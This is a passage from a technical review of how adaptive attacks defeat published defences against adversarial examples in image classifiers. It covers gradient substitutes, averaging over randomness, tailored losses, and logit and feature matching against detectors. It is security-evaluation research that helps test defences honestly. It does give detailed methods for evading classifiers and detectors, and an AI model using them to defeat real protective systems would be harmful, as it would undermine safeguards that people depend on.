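A realistic version uses a generator, a network G trained to turn a list of random numbers z into images that look like the training data. If a defence replaces each input with the nearest image G can produce, it should leave G's own outputs unchanged. The attacker can therefore search those outputs for an image that is close to the original and gets the wrong label.

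### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on the nine defences from ICLR 2018. The first seven in the table rely on obfuscated gradients. Some of the papers also combined their defence with adversarial training, but the accuracies in the table are for the defence alone.

| Defence | Data and budget | What hides the gradient | What the attack used | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
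| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Discrete code | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, 0.005 (normalised ℓ2) | Discrete and random steps | BPDA, EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Nearest-neighbour search | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Randomness | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Randomness | EOT | 0% |
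| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Long loop | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, 0.005 (normalised ℓ2) | Long loop | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Nothing | Iterative attack | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 (ℓ∞) | Nothing | Iterative attack | 15% |

The attacks broke the first six completely and Defense-GAN partly. Cascade adversarial training, in the last row, shows that a model can be weak even when its gradients are not hidden. Its original evaluation had already measured 16% accuracy under a strong attack, so the reported figure needed no correction, but ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% at the same perturbation budget.

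Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of binary digits. With ten levels, digit k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Because the encoding changes in jumps, they built a form of PGD for discrete inputs, and the defence kept 50% accuracy under that attack. Athalye and colleagues used max(x − k/10, 0) as the substitute for digit k. For 0.66 it gives 0.56, 0.46 and so on down to 0.06, followed by zeros. These values are not very close to 1111110000, but they rise and fall with the pixel enough to guide the attack. Accuracy fell to 1% at half the perturbation budget and to 0% at the full budget.

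The resizing defence scales a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330, then pads it with zeros at a random position to a width of 331, which gives about 12,500 combinations. The designers' best attack, which left accuracy at 32.8%, optimised against a small number of combinations picked in advance, and Athalye and colleagues concluded that it had overfitted to them. EOT draws new random combinations at every step, without needing to try them all. It reduced accuracy to 0% and made the network give the attacker's chosen label every time, even when an image counted as a success only if it worked on all ten of ten random draws.

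Stochastic activation pruning, the defence mentioned earlier, randomly switches off units, with a probability that depends on the size of each unit's output, and scales up the rest. Its designers had tested it only against a single gradient step computed from one random draw. Averaging the gradient over ten draws at each step cut accuracy to 9%, even at a budget of 0.015, about half the budget in the table. The attack also needed a numerical fix, because the backward pass divided by numbers very close to zero, which made the gradients explode.

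PixelDefend assumes that adversarial examples are improbable images. Before classifying an image, it searches for a more probable one within the budget, using a PixelCNN, a model that estimates how likely an image is. Its designers reported 46% accuracy and dismissed an end-to-end attack because differentiating through the search would take a lot of computation and the gradients would vanish. An attacker can avoid differentiating through the search by treating it as the identity function when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 9% this way, using a closely related image model that had trained weights available. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra robustness.

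The input-transformation defence offered a choice of five transformations, and attacking them took EOT, BPDA or both. Cropping and rescaling are random but smooth, so EOT was enough. Reducing the number of colour levels and JPEG compression are deterministic but not smooth, so the attack used BPDA with the identity. The last two, which rebuild images after dropping pixels or from patches of other pictures, needed both. The JPEG results have held up, with *DRIFT* reporting 0% accuracy under BPDA and EOT on four ImageNet models at 4/255. *DRIFT* promotes a rival defence, but there is little reason to doubt this number.

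Local intrinsic dimensionality was proposed as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. It measures how an image's nearest neighbours are spread around it. A gradient can pull the image towards its current neighbours, but these may be the wrong ones to aim for, and attacks that tried to lower the measure directly got stuck. Athalye and colleagues made adversarial examples that the undefended classifier got wrong with high confidence, without repairing that gradient. The detector based on the measure passed 97% of them as ordinary images, compared with 98% of real ones.

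### Defense-GAN, the partial success

Defense-GAN searches for the generator input z whose image G(z) is closest to the image being classified, then classifies G(z) instead. The search uses many steps of gradient descent from several random starts. Defense-GAN's designers attacked it by differentiating through the whole search. With no limit on the perturbation, a working attack should fool the classifier on nearly every image, but theirs fooled the weakest version on 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%, so their gradients were clearly not working.

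Athalye and colleagues first assumed that the search was perfect and attacked by reparameterisation:

minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is small when the classifier gives a wrong label. The gradient passes through G only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. After 50,000 steps per image, which took less than a minute, the attack had succeeded on every image, with changes about 45% larger than an undefended classifier required. So adversarial examples exist among the generator's own outputs, and the principle behind the defence is unsound.

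The real Defense-GAN survived this attack because its search is imprecise. Even when the generator can produce an image exactly, the search often returns a slightly different one, which is no longer adversarial. Athalye and colleagues fell back on BPDA with the identity, which left 55% accuracy even with a generous perturbation budget. Their normalised figure of 0.005 corresponds to an ordinary ℓ2 norm of about 3.9 on an MNIST digit, while fooling the undefended network took only 1.45 on average. This experiment cannot settle whether the remaining 55% reflects real robustness or an attack that was still too weak.

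### Three defences that had been tested adaptively

By 2020 most designers knew about BPDA and EOT. Tramèr and colleagues found that several had used the right tool in the wrong place.

k-Winners-Take-All hides gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change in the input can alter which units survive and make the logits jump. Between the jumps the loss is roughly flat, and the gradient describes only the small plateau the image happens to be on. With adversarial training, the designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

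Averaging also helps here, even though this defence has no randomness. The staircase m = 0.25 − round(10x)/10 has zero slope at 0.22, but it falls from 0.05 at 0.17 to −0.05 at 0.27. Its average slope over that interval is therefore −1, which is the information the attacker wants. Tramèr and colleagues did something similar in 3,072 dimensions. At each of 100 steps, they estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations, drawn in opposite pairs with a typical size equal to the budget. The attack reduced accuracy from 50% to 0.16% and took about two million evaluations per image.

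ME-Net deletes a random share of an image's pixels and reconstructs the picture with a method for filling in incomplete matrices. Its designers attacked it using BPDA with the identity and restarted the attack many times to allow for the randomness. Restarts do not help much if each step follows a gradient from only one random mask. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced an accuracy of 35% with BPDA alone. When they averaged the gradient over 40 masks at each step, accuracy fell to 15%.

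They then found that the identity was a poor substitute, because on CIFAR-10 the reconstruction barely worked and its output looked much like the image with the pixels still missing. But a more faithful version of BPDA, which differentiated through the mask and skipped only the reconstruction, did slightly worse. The explanation was apparently that training on damaged images had made the classifier itself a little robust, since they could not push its accuracy below 10% even without any cleaning.

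Mixup Inference makes 15 blends of the input, each 60% input and 40% another image, and averages their logits. The designers' adaptive attack ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy. Averaging perturbations from failed attacks mostly produces one that also fails. Blending is a smooth operation, so Tramèr and colleagues included it in the attack and took gradients through all 15 blends, choosing new images at each step. After 50 steps, accuracy was 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence, so nearly all of the apparent gain had disappeared.

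### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that feeds the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, attaches small classifiers to many of the network's layers, and combines their answers. The defence looked unusually promising because it had high accuracy on ordinary images without adversarial training. Also, when an attacker optimised a blank picture to be classified as "cat", the result had cat-like features, which researchers had previously seen in robust models.

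Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss around an image and found it covered in spikes. When they ran the planted-example test of Zimmermann and colleagues, the original attack found only 60% of the planted examples. Much of the difficulty came from CrossMax, the rule that combines the layers' scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score, then each class's highest score across layers, and takes the third-highest resulting score for each class.

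They attacked a copy of the model that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, and tested the resulting images on the real defence. The table adds one change at a time, at 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| CrossMax replaced by an average during the attack | 32.6% | 22.2% |
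| EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and the margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. This attack uses a substitute on both the forward and backward passes, which Athalye and colleagues had found to work badly. I suspect that whether this works depends on how similar the substitute is to the target. Tramèr and colleagues had noted that attacks on a substitute can be strong if it is nearly identical to the target, and here the two had the same weights.

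The evaluation used only 100 images, so the final figures could be off by about six points either way, but that margin is too small to support a claim of 62%. An earlier version of the report had a more serious error, which Fort found. Its attack ran in several stages and restarted the perturbation budget at each one, so some perturbations were up to ten times too large. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images to disk and checked them with a separate program, which any attacker could also do.

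Designers now often run such tests themselves. *DIGN* (2026) proposes a defence that combines noise with filtering. It reports about 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a BPDA attack, and about the same under a gradient-free attack with 5,000 queries per image. But the BPDA attack ran for only 20 steps, with the noise switched off during the search, and the gradient-free attack averaged scores rather than gradients. Neither test combined BPDA with gradients averaged over the noise, which reduced ME-Net's accuracy from 35% to 15%.

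### When the substitute is a poor match

BPDA works if a small change to the input moves the substitute's output in roughly the same direction as the defence's output. Suppose a defence turned every image into its negative and used a classifier trained on negatives. If the attacker used the identity as the substitute, every step would go in exactly the wrong direction, and the attack would make the model more accurate.

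Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, measured the effect of the substitute on defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. They compared the compressor's own gradient with two versions of BPDA. One used the identity, and the other used a network trained to imitate the compressor. The table gives ImageNet accuracy at 8/255 after ten steps:

| Compressor | No attack | Own gradient | Identity | Trained imitation |
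|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.7% | 3.2% | 0.02% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 9.0% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 6.7% | 32.2% | 8.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 23.9% | 50.8% | 26.6% |

That column uses a smoothed version of JPEG, which has no usable gradient of its own. Using only the compressor's own gradient would have made Hyperprior look almost perfectly robust. Replacing that gradient with random noise made hardly any difference, which confirms that the gradient carried no information. Using only the identity would have overstated CRDR's robustness by 27 points. CRDR and HiFiC fill in invented but realistic detail, so their output differs from their input in ways that the identity does not capture.

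The longer runs by Räber and colleagues support a weaker version of their conclusion that realistic reconstruction itself makes a defence harder to attack. With 400 attack steps instead of ten, on a smaller set of images, CRDR's accuracy fell from 24.4% to 6.5%, compared with 1.5% for its less realistic setting. Realism still helped, but most of the accuracy in the ten-step test came from stopping the attack early.

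Spiking neural networks pose the same problem in every layer. Their units imitate nerve cells: each one fires if its internal potential exceeds a threshold and otherwise stays silent, so its output is a step with no useful slope. Both training and attacks therefore rely on a substitute, commonly

slope ≈ α / (2 · (1 + (παu/2)²))

where u is the distance from the threshold and α sets the sharpness. A sharp curve resembles the real step more closely but vanishes faster. At α = 10 the slope is 5 at the threshold and 0.02 one unit away; at α = 2 it is 1 and 0.09. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) had already found that the choice of substitute strongly affects how well an attack works, although earlier research had reported that it mattered little for training.

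Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, adjust the sharpness of the substitute curve for each unit during the attack, widening it where the unit's potential tends to lie far from the threshold. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this raised attack success from 75.1% with the substitute used in training to 88.4%. One well-chosen sharpness for the whole network reached 84.0%, which is two-thirds of that gain. The effect was larger on a network with a newer type of unit, where success rose from 78.6% to 98.6%. Success rates were still rising slowly after 1,000 steps, so even these figures may overstate the networks' robustness.

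### Training against a weak attack

Poor gradients do more damage when the defender also trains on them. If the attack used in adversarial training follows poor gradients, it finds only weak adversarial images. The network learns to classify those but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. Training may even push the network toward less useful gradients, because they lower the loss on the attack's images as well as real robustness would.

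Three of the defences above illustrate this on CIFAR-10. The first row uses a budget of 0.031 and the others 8/255, which is almost the same:

| Defence combined with adversarial training | Accuracy under the weaker attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% |

Adversarial training without thermometer encoding kept 47% accuracy in Athalye and colleagues' tests, and an ordinary network of the type used for ME-Net keeps over 40%. In each case the designers made a working defence less robust by adding a component that hid the gradients. The thermometer results had included a clue, because adversarial examples made for an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack had reduced it only to 80%.

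Wang and colleagues argue that the same thing is happening with spiking networks, which researchers usually train against five to ten PGD steps with the standard substitute. The remedy is to train against the stronger attack, but this takes much more computation. If each of seven PGD steps averages over 40 random draws, as in the attack on ME-Net, every update takes 281 gradient computations instead of about eight. One version of ME-Net was so slow that Tramèr and colleagues estimated adversarial training would take around ten years of processor time, and they did not attempt it.

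## How is the attack's objective fitted to a particular defence?

A good gradient is of little use to an attacker if it is the gradient of the wrong loss. When a defence adds a detector, combines several networks, or chooses the label by an unusual rule, a loss designed for an ordinary classifier can rise without bringing the attack closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues call the choice of loss the key component of any adaptive attack.

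### From reading the paper to breaking the defence

Tramèr and colleagues used the same process for each of the thirteen defences they evaluated. They read the paper for reasons the defence might still be vulnerable, then studied its code and wrote down their hypotheses. They tried the simplest attack that might work, usually gradient descent on a new loss. When it failed, they looked for the cause by plotting the loss, inspecting the logits or attacking one component alone, and tried again. Reading the code sometimes showed that the designers had run a different attack from the one in their paper's appendix, as with Mixup Inference.

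They describe several recurring themes:

- Keep the attack simple, and add a component only after a simpler version has failed.
- Attack the whole defence at once if it is differentiable, including any step that cleans the input.
- In a complicated defence, find the one or two parts that decide the outcome and aim at those.
- Look for an objective that is easier to optimise, such as one particular wrong class.
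- Check that a higher loss really means a better attack.
- Try different search methods on the same loss, including methods without gradients.
- If the defence includes adversarial training, train it against a strong adaptive attack.

Simple attacks are easier to fix when they fail. Plain gradient descent on a single loss can fail for only a few reasons, but an attack with four loss terms and an approximate gradient could fail for many reasons at once.

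One of the thirteen defences, which compresses each image with a Fourier-type transform, took hardly any new work to attack. Its designers had tested it only with adversarial examples made for the classifier without the compression. Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in the attack and kept the loss unchanged. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 on an undefended network.

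Tramèr and colleagues weakened all thirteen defences, reducing most to roughly the accuracy of an undefended model or below. The designers of twelve replied when contacted and confirmed the results. The team had picked the defences before attacking them and reported every case, so they did not select the thirteen for being breakable. But they chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so their results do not estimate how often published defences fail. All the tools they used were already well known, but the original evaluations had lacked a good way of applying them.

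### When a higher loss does not mean a better attack

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if raising it always makes the attack more likely to succeed. A consistent loss may still be hard to optimise, but with an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser could maximise it and return an image that the defence handles correctly. Cross-entropy is mildly inconsistent, since it can be higher for a correctly labelled image than for a mislabelled one.

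Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, proposed a defence whose original attack had this problem in a more serious form. They train one detector for each class. Detector k gives an image x a score hₖ(x), which should be high only if x is a genuine member of class k. Its training set contains unaltered images of class k, and images of other classes that PGD has altered to raise the detector's score. There are two ways to use the detectors:

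- In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier chooses the label, and the system rejects the image if the detector for that label gives a score below a threshold.
- In the generative version, the label is the class whose detector gives the highest score, and the system rejects the image if even that score is too low.

In both versions the attacker needs a wrong label that the system accepts. To attack the generative version, Yin and colleagues maximised the highest score among the wrong classes:

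maxᵢ≠ᵧ hᵢ(x′)

Suppose the image shows a cat, and the detectors score it 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. If the attack adds 5 to every score, the loss rises from 1 to 6, but cat now scores 9, so the label is still right. Because the loss doesn't depend on the true class's score, the attack could keep raising the loss this way indefinitely without changing the label.

The attack on the integrated version first used the margin loss to fool the ordinary classifier, then switched to the loss above. Suppose the classifier now labels the cat a dog, and the detectors give −2 for dog and 3 for truck. The attack keeps raising the truck score, although the system uses only the dog detector. This uses up the perturbation budget without making the system more likely to accept the image.

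Yin and colleagues chose this loss after trying alternatives. They first merged the classifier and the detectors into a single function, but the search got stuck, with the classifier's label flipping back and forth while the detectors kept rejecting the image. When they attacked only the detectors, the highest-score loss worked much better than the margin loss or cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues thought the evaluation was well designed and at first expected the defence to survive their own attacks.

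An obvious repair for the integrated version is to raise the score of whichever wrong class the classifier currently predicts. If the prediction then changes from dog to truck, however, the work on the dog detector is wasted. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by fixing a target class t from the start:

Lₜ(x′) = zₜ − maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ

loss = Lₜ(x′) while Lₜ(x′) < κ, and hₜ(x′) after that

The attack first makes the classifier choose the target class t by a small margin κ, so that the label is not too fragile, and then raises the score of detector t. For the generative version, the detector scores h replace the logits z. In both cases, the attack ran 100 PGD steps towards each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a false positive rate of 5%.

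| Version | Original attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

The generative version was less robust than a network with ordinary adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the training objective is part of the reason. It trains the wrong detectors to give altered images low scores, but does not train the right detector to keep giving them high scores.

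They stopped there, although neither figure was close to zero. They judged that the defence seemed unlikely to mask gradients and that their attack was probably too simple to contain a mistake. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only 1% more. They also noted that raising a detector's score without limiting the perturbation produces recognisable pictures of its class, as happens with other robust models. This last argument now looks weak, because the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence had a similar property and its accuracy under attack later fell to 11%. The extra steps and restarts are better evidence, but they show only that this attack had nearly converged.

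### Aiming at one wrong class at a time

Attacking each wrong class in turn also helps when there is no detector. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) named this approach MultiTargeted in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. On each run, the attacker picks a wrong class t and maximises zₜ − zᵧ, where y is the true class. Any wrong label counts as a success, so the attack as a whole is still untargeted.

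A small example shows how this can beat the ordinary margin loss. Suppose an attacker can change a single input by any d from −1 to 1, and there are two wrong classes:

z₁ − zᵧ = −0.6 + 0.5d

z₂ − zᵧ = −0.6 − 0.8d

Class 1 can never win, because its difference peaks at −0.1, at d = 1. Class 2 wins at d = −1, where its difference is 0.2. The margin loss is the larger of the two differences, so it rises in both directions from d = 0. An attack that starts to the right of 0 moves right and fails, while one that starts to the left succeeds. At least one of two random starts therefore succeeds 75% of the time. With one MultiTargeted run for each wrong class, the attack always succeeds, because the run aimed at class 2 moves left from any starting point.

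The same argument applies to any linear classifier and any convex set of permitted changes. The margin loss is a maximum of several linear functions, so it can have separate peaks at different edges of the permitted region. Each difference between a wrong class's score and the correct class's score is linear, so it has no false peaks. Gowal and colleagues prove that running the attack once per wrong class always finds the best attack in this setting.

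In a test on a million random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two random starts found an adversarial example 96.16% of the time when one existed. The rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes could be reached. A good classifier tends to confuse an image with few other classes, so ordinary PGD is most likely to miss adversarial examples on the models where a tester most needs to find them.

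There is no such guarantee for deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues constructed examples in which ordinary PGD does better than MultiTargeted. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group had trained against PGD, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 44.03%, almost the same as the 44.04% that Croce and Hein later measured with four attacks combined. On the group's MNIST network, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 88.36%, but ordinary PGD with carefully tuned settings reduced it slightly further, to 88.21%. Tuning can therefore provide some of the benefit of a better loss.

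The number of runs grows with the number of classes. CIFAR-10 needs nine runs per image, but ImageNet would need 999, so Gowal and colleagues suggest targeting only the wrong classes with the highest logits.

An attacker can also change the loss during a run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin loss was the most reliable single loss on average, but cross-entropy beat it on some models. Using cross-entropy for part of the run and the margin loss for the rest lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 percentage points on average. Combining cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered it by 1.39 points.

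### Fooling a classifier and its detector together

To evade a detector, an attacker must make an image that gets a wrong label and also passes the detector as normal. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detection methods from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against a standard strong attack that ignored the detector. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten with attacks built for each detector. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

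One of the ten methods, by Gong and colleagues, trains a second network to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. It caught 98% of adversarial MNIST digits from an attacker who ignored it. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner merged the two networks into one classifier with an extra class for "adversarial". The original N classes keep their logits, and the extra class gets

(D(x) + 1) · (the largest logit)

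where D(x) is positive if the detector flags the image and negative if it doesn't. If the largest logit is 8 and D is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and wins. If D is −0.25, it scores 6 and loses. An image that the merged network assigns to class t has therefore fooled both parts. Carlini and Wagner ran their usual attack on the merged network and succeeded every time. The average size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31 in the ℓ2 norm.

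They chose this formula because it is mostly linear in the logits, which keeps its size fairly steady. If its size varied widely, no value would work for c, the constant in their attack that balances success against keeping the change to the input small.

The same formula failed against another of the ten detectors, which runs the network about 30 times with dropout (randomly switching off units) and flags an image if the predictions vary too much. Carlini and Wagner replaced D with this measure of uncertainty, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. The uncertainty is calculated from probabilities rather than logits, so its size varied too much for any value of c to work.

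Carlini and Wagner then dropped the uncertainty measure from the loss. An image that gets the same wrong label under nearly every random choice of units will have low uncertainty anyway, so they drew several fixed versions of the network and minimised the sum of their ordinary attack losses. This fooled the defence 98% of the time. They still considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken, because fooling it on CIFAR-10 required a change to the image about five times larger, although people still could not see the change. A tester who stopped after the first attack would have concluded that the detector catches 60% of an informed attacker's attempts.

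Carlini and Wagner added a separate penalty for detection when they attacked a third detector, which estimates how typical an image's internal features are of its predicted class. They first found an image that fooled the classifier, then started a second search from that image with the penalty included. The penalty dropped to zero once the image looked more typical than half of the training images, so the attack did not make the image more typical than it needed to be. On MNIST, the average change to the image rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the detector was useless even against ordinary adversarial examples, 80% of which looked more typical than the originals.

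Two goals can also conflict if one depends on an output that is still changing. Temporal Dependency, the speech detector mentioned earlier, transcribes the first part of a recording and compares it with the beginning of the full transcript. An attacker could push the partial transcript towards the current full one, but the full transcript is also moving towards the attacker's chosen phrase. Tramèr and colleagues instead pushed both towards the chosen phrase, which stays the same throughout.

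### Why three attacks failed the same test

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proposed a detector that needs no second network. They observed that adversarial perturbations are closely fitted to one image, so random noise partly undoes them and shifts the logits back towards the true class. Their detector adds noise many times and checks whether any other class's logit rises relative to the predicted class's.

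Let y be the predicted class, i another class, and η the random noise. The detector measures the average change in zᵢ − zᵧ when it adds noise, and flags the image if the change exceeds a threshold for any i. Writing the average over the noise as E, the change splits into two terms:

E[ zᵢ(x + η) − zᵧ(x + η) ] + [ zᵧ(x) − zᵢ(x) ] = s₁ + s₂

The term s₁ is minus the predicted class's average lead over class i when noise is added to the image, and s₂ is its lead on the image itself. On an ordinary image the two leads are similar, so the terms nearly cancel. The made-up figures below show how three kinds of attack disrupt this cancellation. In these examples, the threshold is 2 and i is the true class of each attacked image.

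| Image | Lead without noise (s₂) | Average lead with noise (−s₁) | s₁ + s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| PGD with EOT | 30 | 26 | 4 |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it produces a wrong label with an abnormally large lead. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, so its lead is small, but a little noise restores the correct label. Averaging PGD's gradient over the noise makes the wrong label more stable, which lowers s₁, but doesn't stop PGD from making the lead too large.

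Roth and colleagues had tried the last of these attacks, averaging across 100 noisy copies at each step. Their detector caught 71.4% of the resulting adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 99.1% for ordinary PGD. They also tried taking gradients through the test, which worked less well, and concluded that even an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it.

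Tramèr and colleagues looked for images with a normal lead and normal stability under noise. Ordinary images have both, so they used one as a model. They picked a clean image xₜ from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂²

The altered image then has nearly the same logits as the clean one, so the classifier gives it the clean image's label, with a typical lead over the other labels. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the altered images. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught fewer, 10%, because each test has to be more lenient to keep the overall false positive rate fixed.

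Matching the logits makes s₂ normal but doesn't control s₁. Tramèr and colleagues therefore added EOT, so that the logits also matched on average under noise. Detection fell to 0%, below the detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary images. Roth and colleagues had averaged over the right noise, but their loss rewarded an excessive lead.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently developed nearly the same attack. They matched the average logits of a whole class, with and without noise, instead of copying one image. With a false positive rate of 5%, the test caught at most 2.2% of their images, compared with between 49% and 88% for PGD averaged over noise, depending on the noise strength.

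Hosseini and colleagues then tried to improve the detector by training a small network on the logits of these new adversarial images. It caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% once the attacker added the new detector to the loss. After 25 rounds of training against new attacks, the detector still caught only 2.9%. They concluded that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. That goes further than their evidence, which comes from one classifier, one dataset and a detector with two small hidden layers. But the results do show that training a detector on existing attacks gives little protection against later ones.

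### Copying a clean image's features

Logit matching is a special case of an older idea by Sabour and colleagues, which the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) calls "feature adversaries". The attacker picks a target image and one layer of the network, then alters another image until it produces nearly the same values at that layer. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Sabour and colleagues also converted the internal values of their altered images back into pictures, and these looked like the target images. Matching a layer's values is useful against detectors because everything the network computes after that layer depends only on those values. If they match a clean image's values, any score or statistic calculated from them will match too.

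Tramèr and colleagues applied this idea to a defence built from generative classifiers, which reconstruct the image and its label separately for each possible class. The defence runs three networks on ten random samples per class and combines four terms into each class's score. It then rejects images whose class probabilities look unusual. Its designers had attacked the whole system at once but could not reduce its accuracy on MNIST to zero, even with a budget of 0.5.

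Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms and found that only the error in reconstructing the label differed much between classes. They ran PGD on that term alone, using 100 random samples instead of ten to get a steadier gradient. The classifier's accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detector caught only 20% of the MNIST images and 10% of the CIFAR-10 images, even though the attack ignored it.

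Trying to lower the detector's statistic directly was slow and did not work. Matching the reconstructed label scores of a clean image succeeded 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. An even simpler attack was possible because the CIFAR-10 version of the defence first passes each image through part of VGG, a standard image network, and gives the rest of the defence only that part's output. Matching this output to a clean image's succeeded every time, without dealing with the three generative networks, the four terms or the detector.

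On MNIST, each adversarial image worked about 90% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attack was limited by the model's randomness, which also makes the model mislabel some unaltered images. They fixed the random samples, which didn't change the model's accuracy on unaltered images. They then ran PGD on the label term and stopped as soon as an image also got past the detector. This attack succeeded on every image.

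Feature matching depends on a weakness of ordinary networks. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) describes pairs of images that look completely different to people but have nearly identical internal features in an ordinary network. Adversarially trained networks have this weakness much less, so Tramèr and colleagues expect that logit matching would probably fail against an adversarially trained classifier combined with the detector from *The Odds are Odd*. They did not test that combination, and a different attack might still defeat it.

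### Aiming at the class centres

A new training loss can also make the usual attack loss a poor choice. The Max-Mahalanobis defence gives each class i a fixed centre μᵢ and trains a network g to place each image's features close to the centre of its class. The defence predicts the class whose centre is nearest to those features.

The defence's designers turned the distances into logits, zᵢ = −‖g(x) − μᵢ‖₂, and attacked with cross-entropy. The largest logit was typically close to 0 and the others around −200. Differences that large leave cross-entropy almost flat, as they did with defensive distillation. Tramèr and colleagues divided the logits by a large constant, which had worked in that case, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 24% to 18%. They took even this small improvement as a warning, because rescaling the logits should not help an attack that already works well.

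They then removed the softmax and aimed at the centres directly. For each wrong class t, they minimised

‖g(x′) − μₜ‖₂²

The gradient of this distance with respect to the features is 2(g(x′) − μₜ), which reaches zero only when the features reach the centre. The attack doesn't have to get that far. Once the features' distance from μₜ is less than half the distance from μₜ to the nearest other centre, no other centre can be closer, so the label must be t. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031. An attacker can ignore the defence paper's extensive theory about where to put the centres, because classifying an image only involves finding the nearest one.

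### Searching along a line

*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* describes a detector with two checks that seem to conflict. An image passes the first if random noise barely changes the network's prediction, and the second if a gradient attack can change its label within a few steps. Ordinary images usually pass both. An adversarial example just past the decision boundary tends to fail the first check, while one far past it tends to fail the second because its label takes too many steps to change.

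The detector's designers attacked it with a sum of four loss terms: one for fooling the classifier, one for stability under noise, and two for staying easy to attack. Only the first term had an adjustable weight, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this term outweighed the others. The last two terms also contain a gradient step, which the designers handled with BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA is only suitable for functions that are already almost differentiable.

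They also noticed that, at a budget of 0.1, PGD had succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss. The two usually differ by a few points at most, and the gap led them to a mistake in the code. The designers' version of PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign. Cross-entropy's gradient is tiny when a network is confident, so many of the steps were far too short. The mistake affected the margin loss less because its gradient varies much less in size.

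The designers later said they had left out the sign on purpose. But the detector's second check used the same code to count steps, so the count depended on the size of the gradient as well as the distance to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have been stronger with the standard version of PGD, although they didn't test this.

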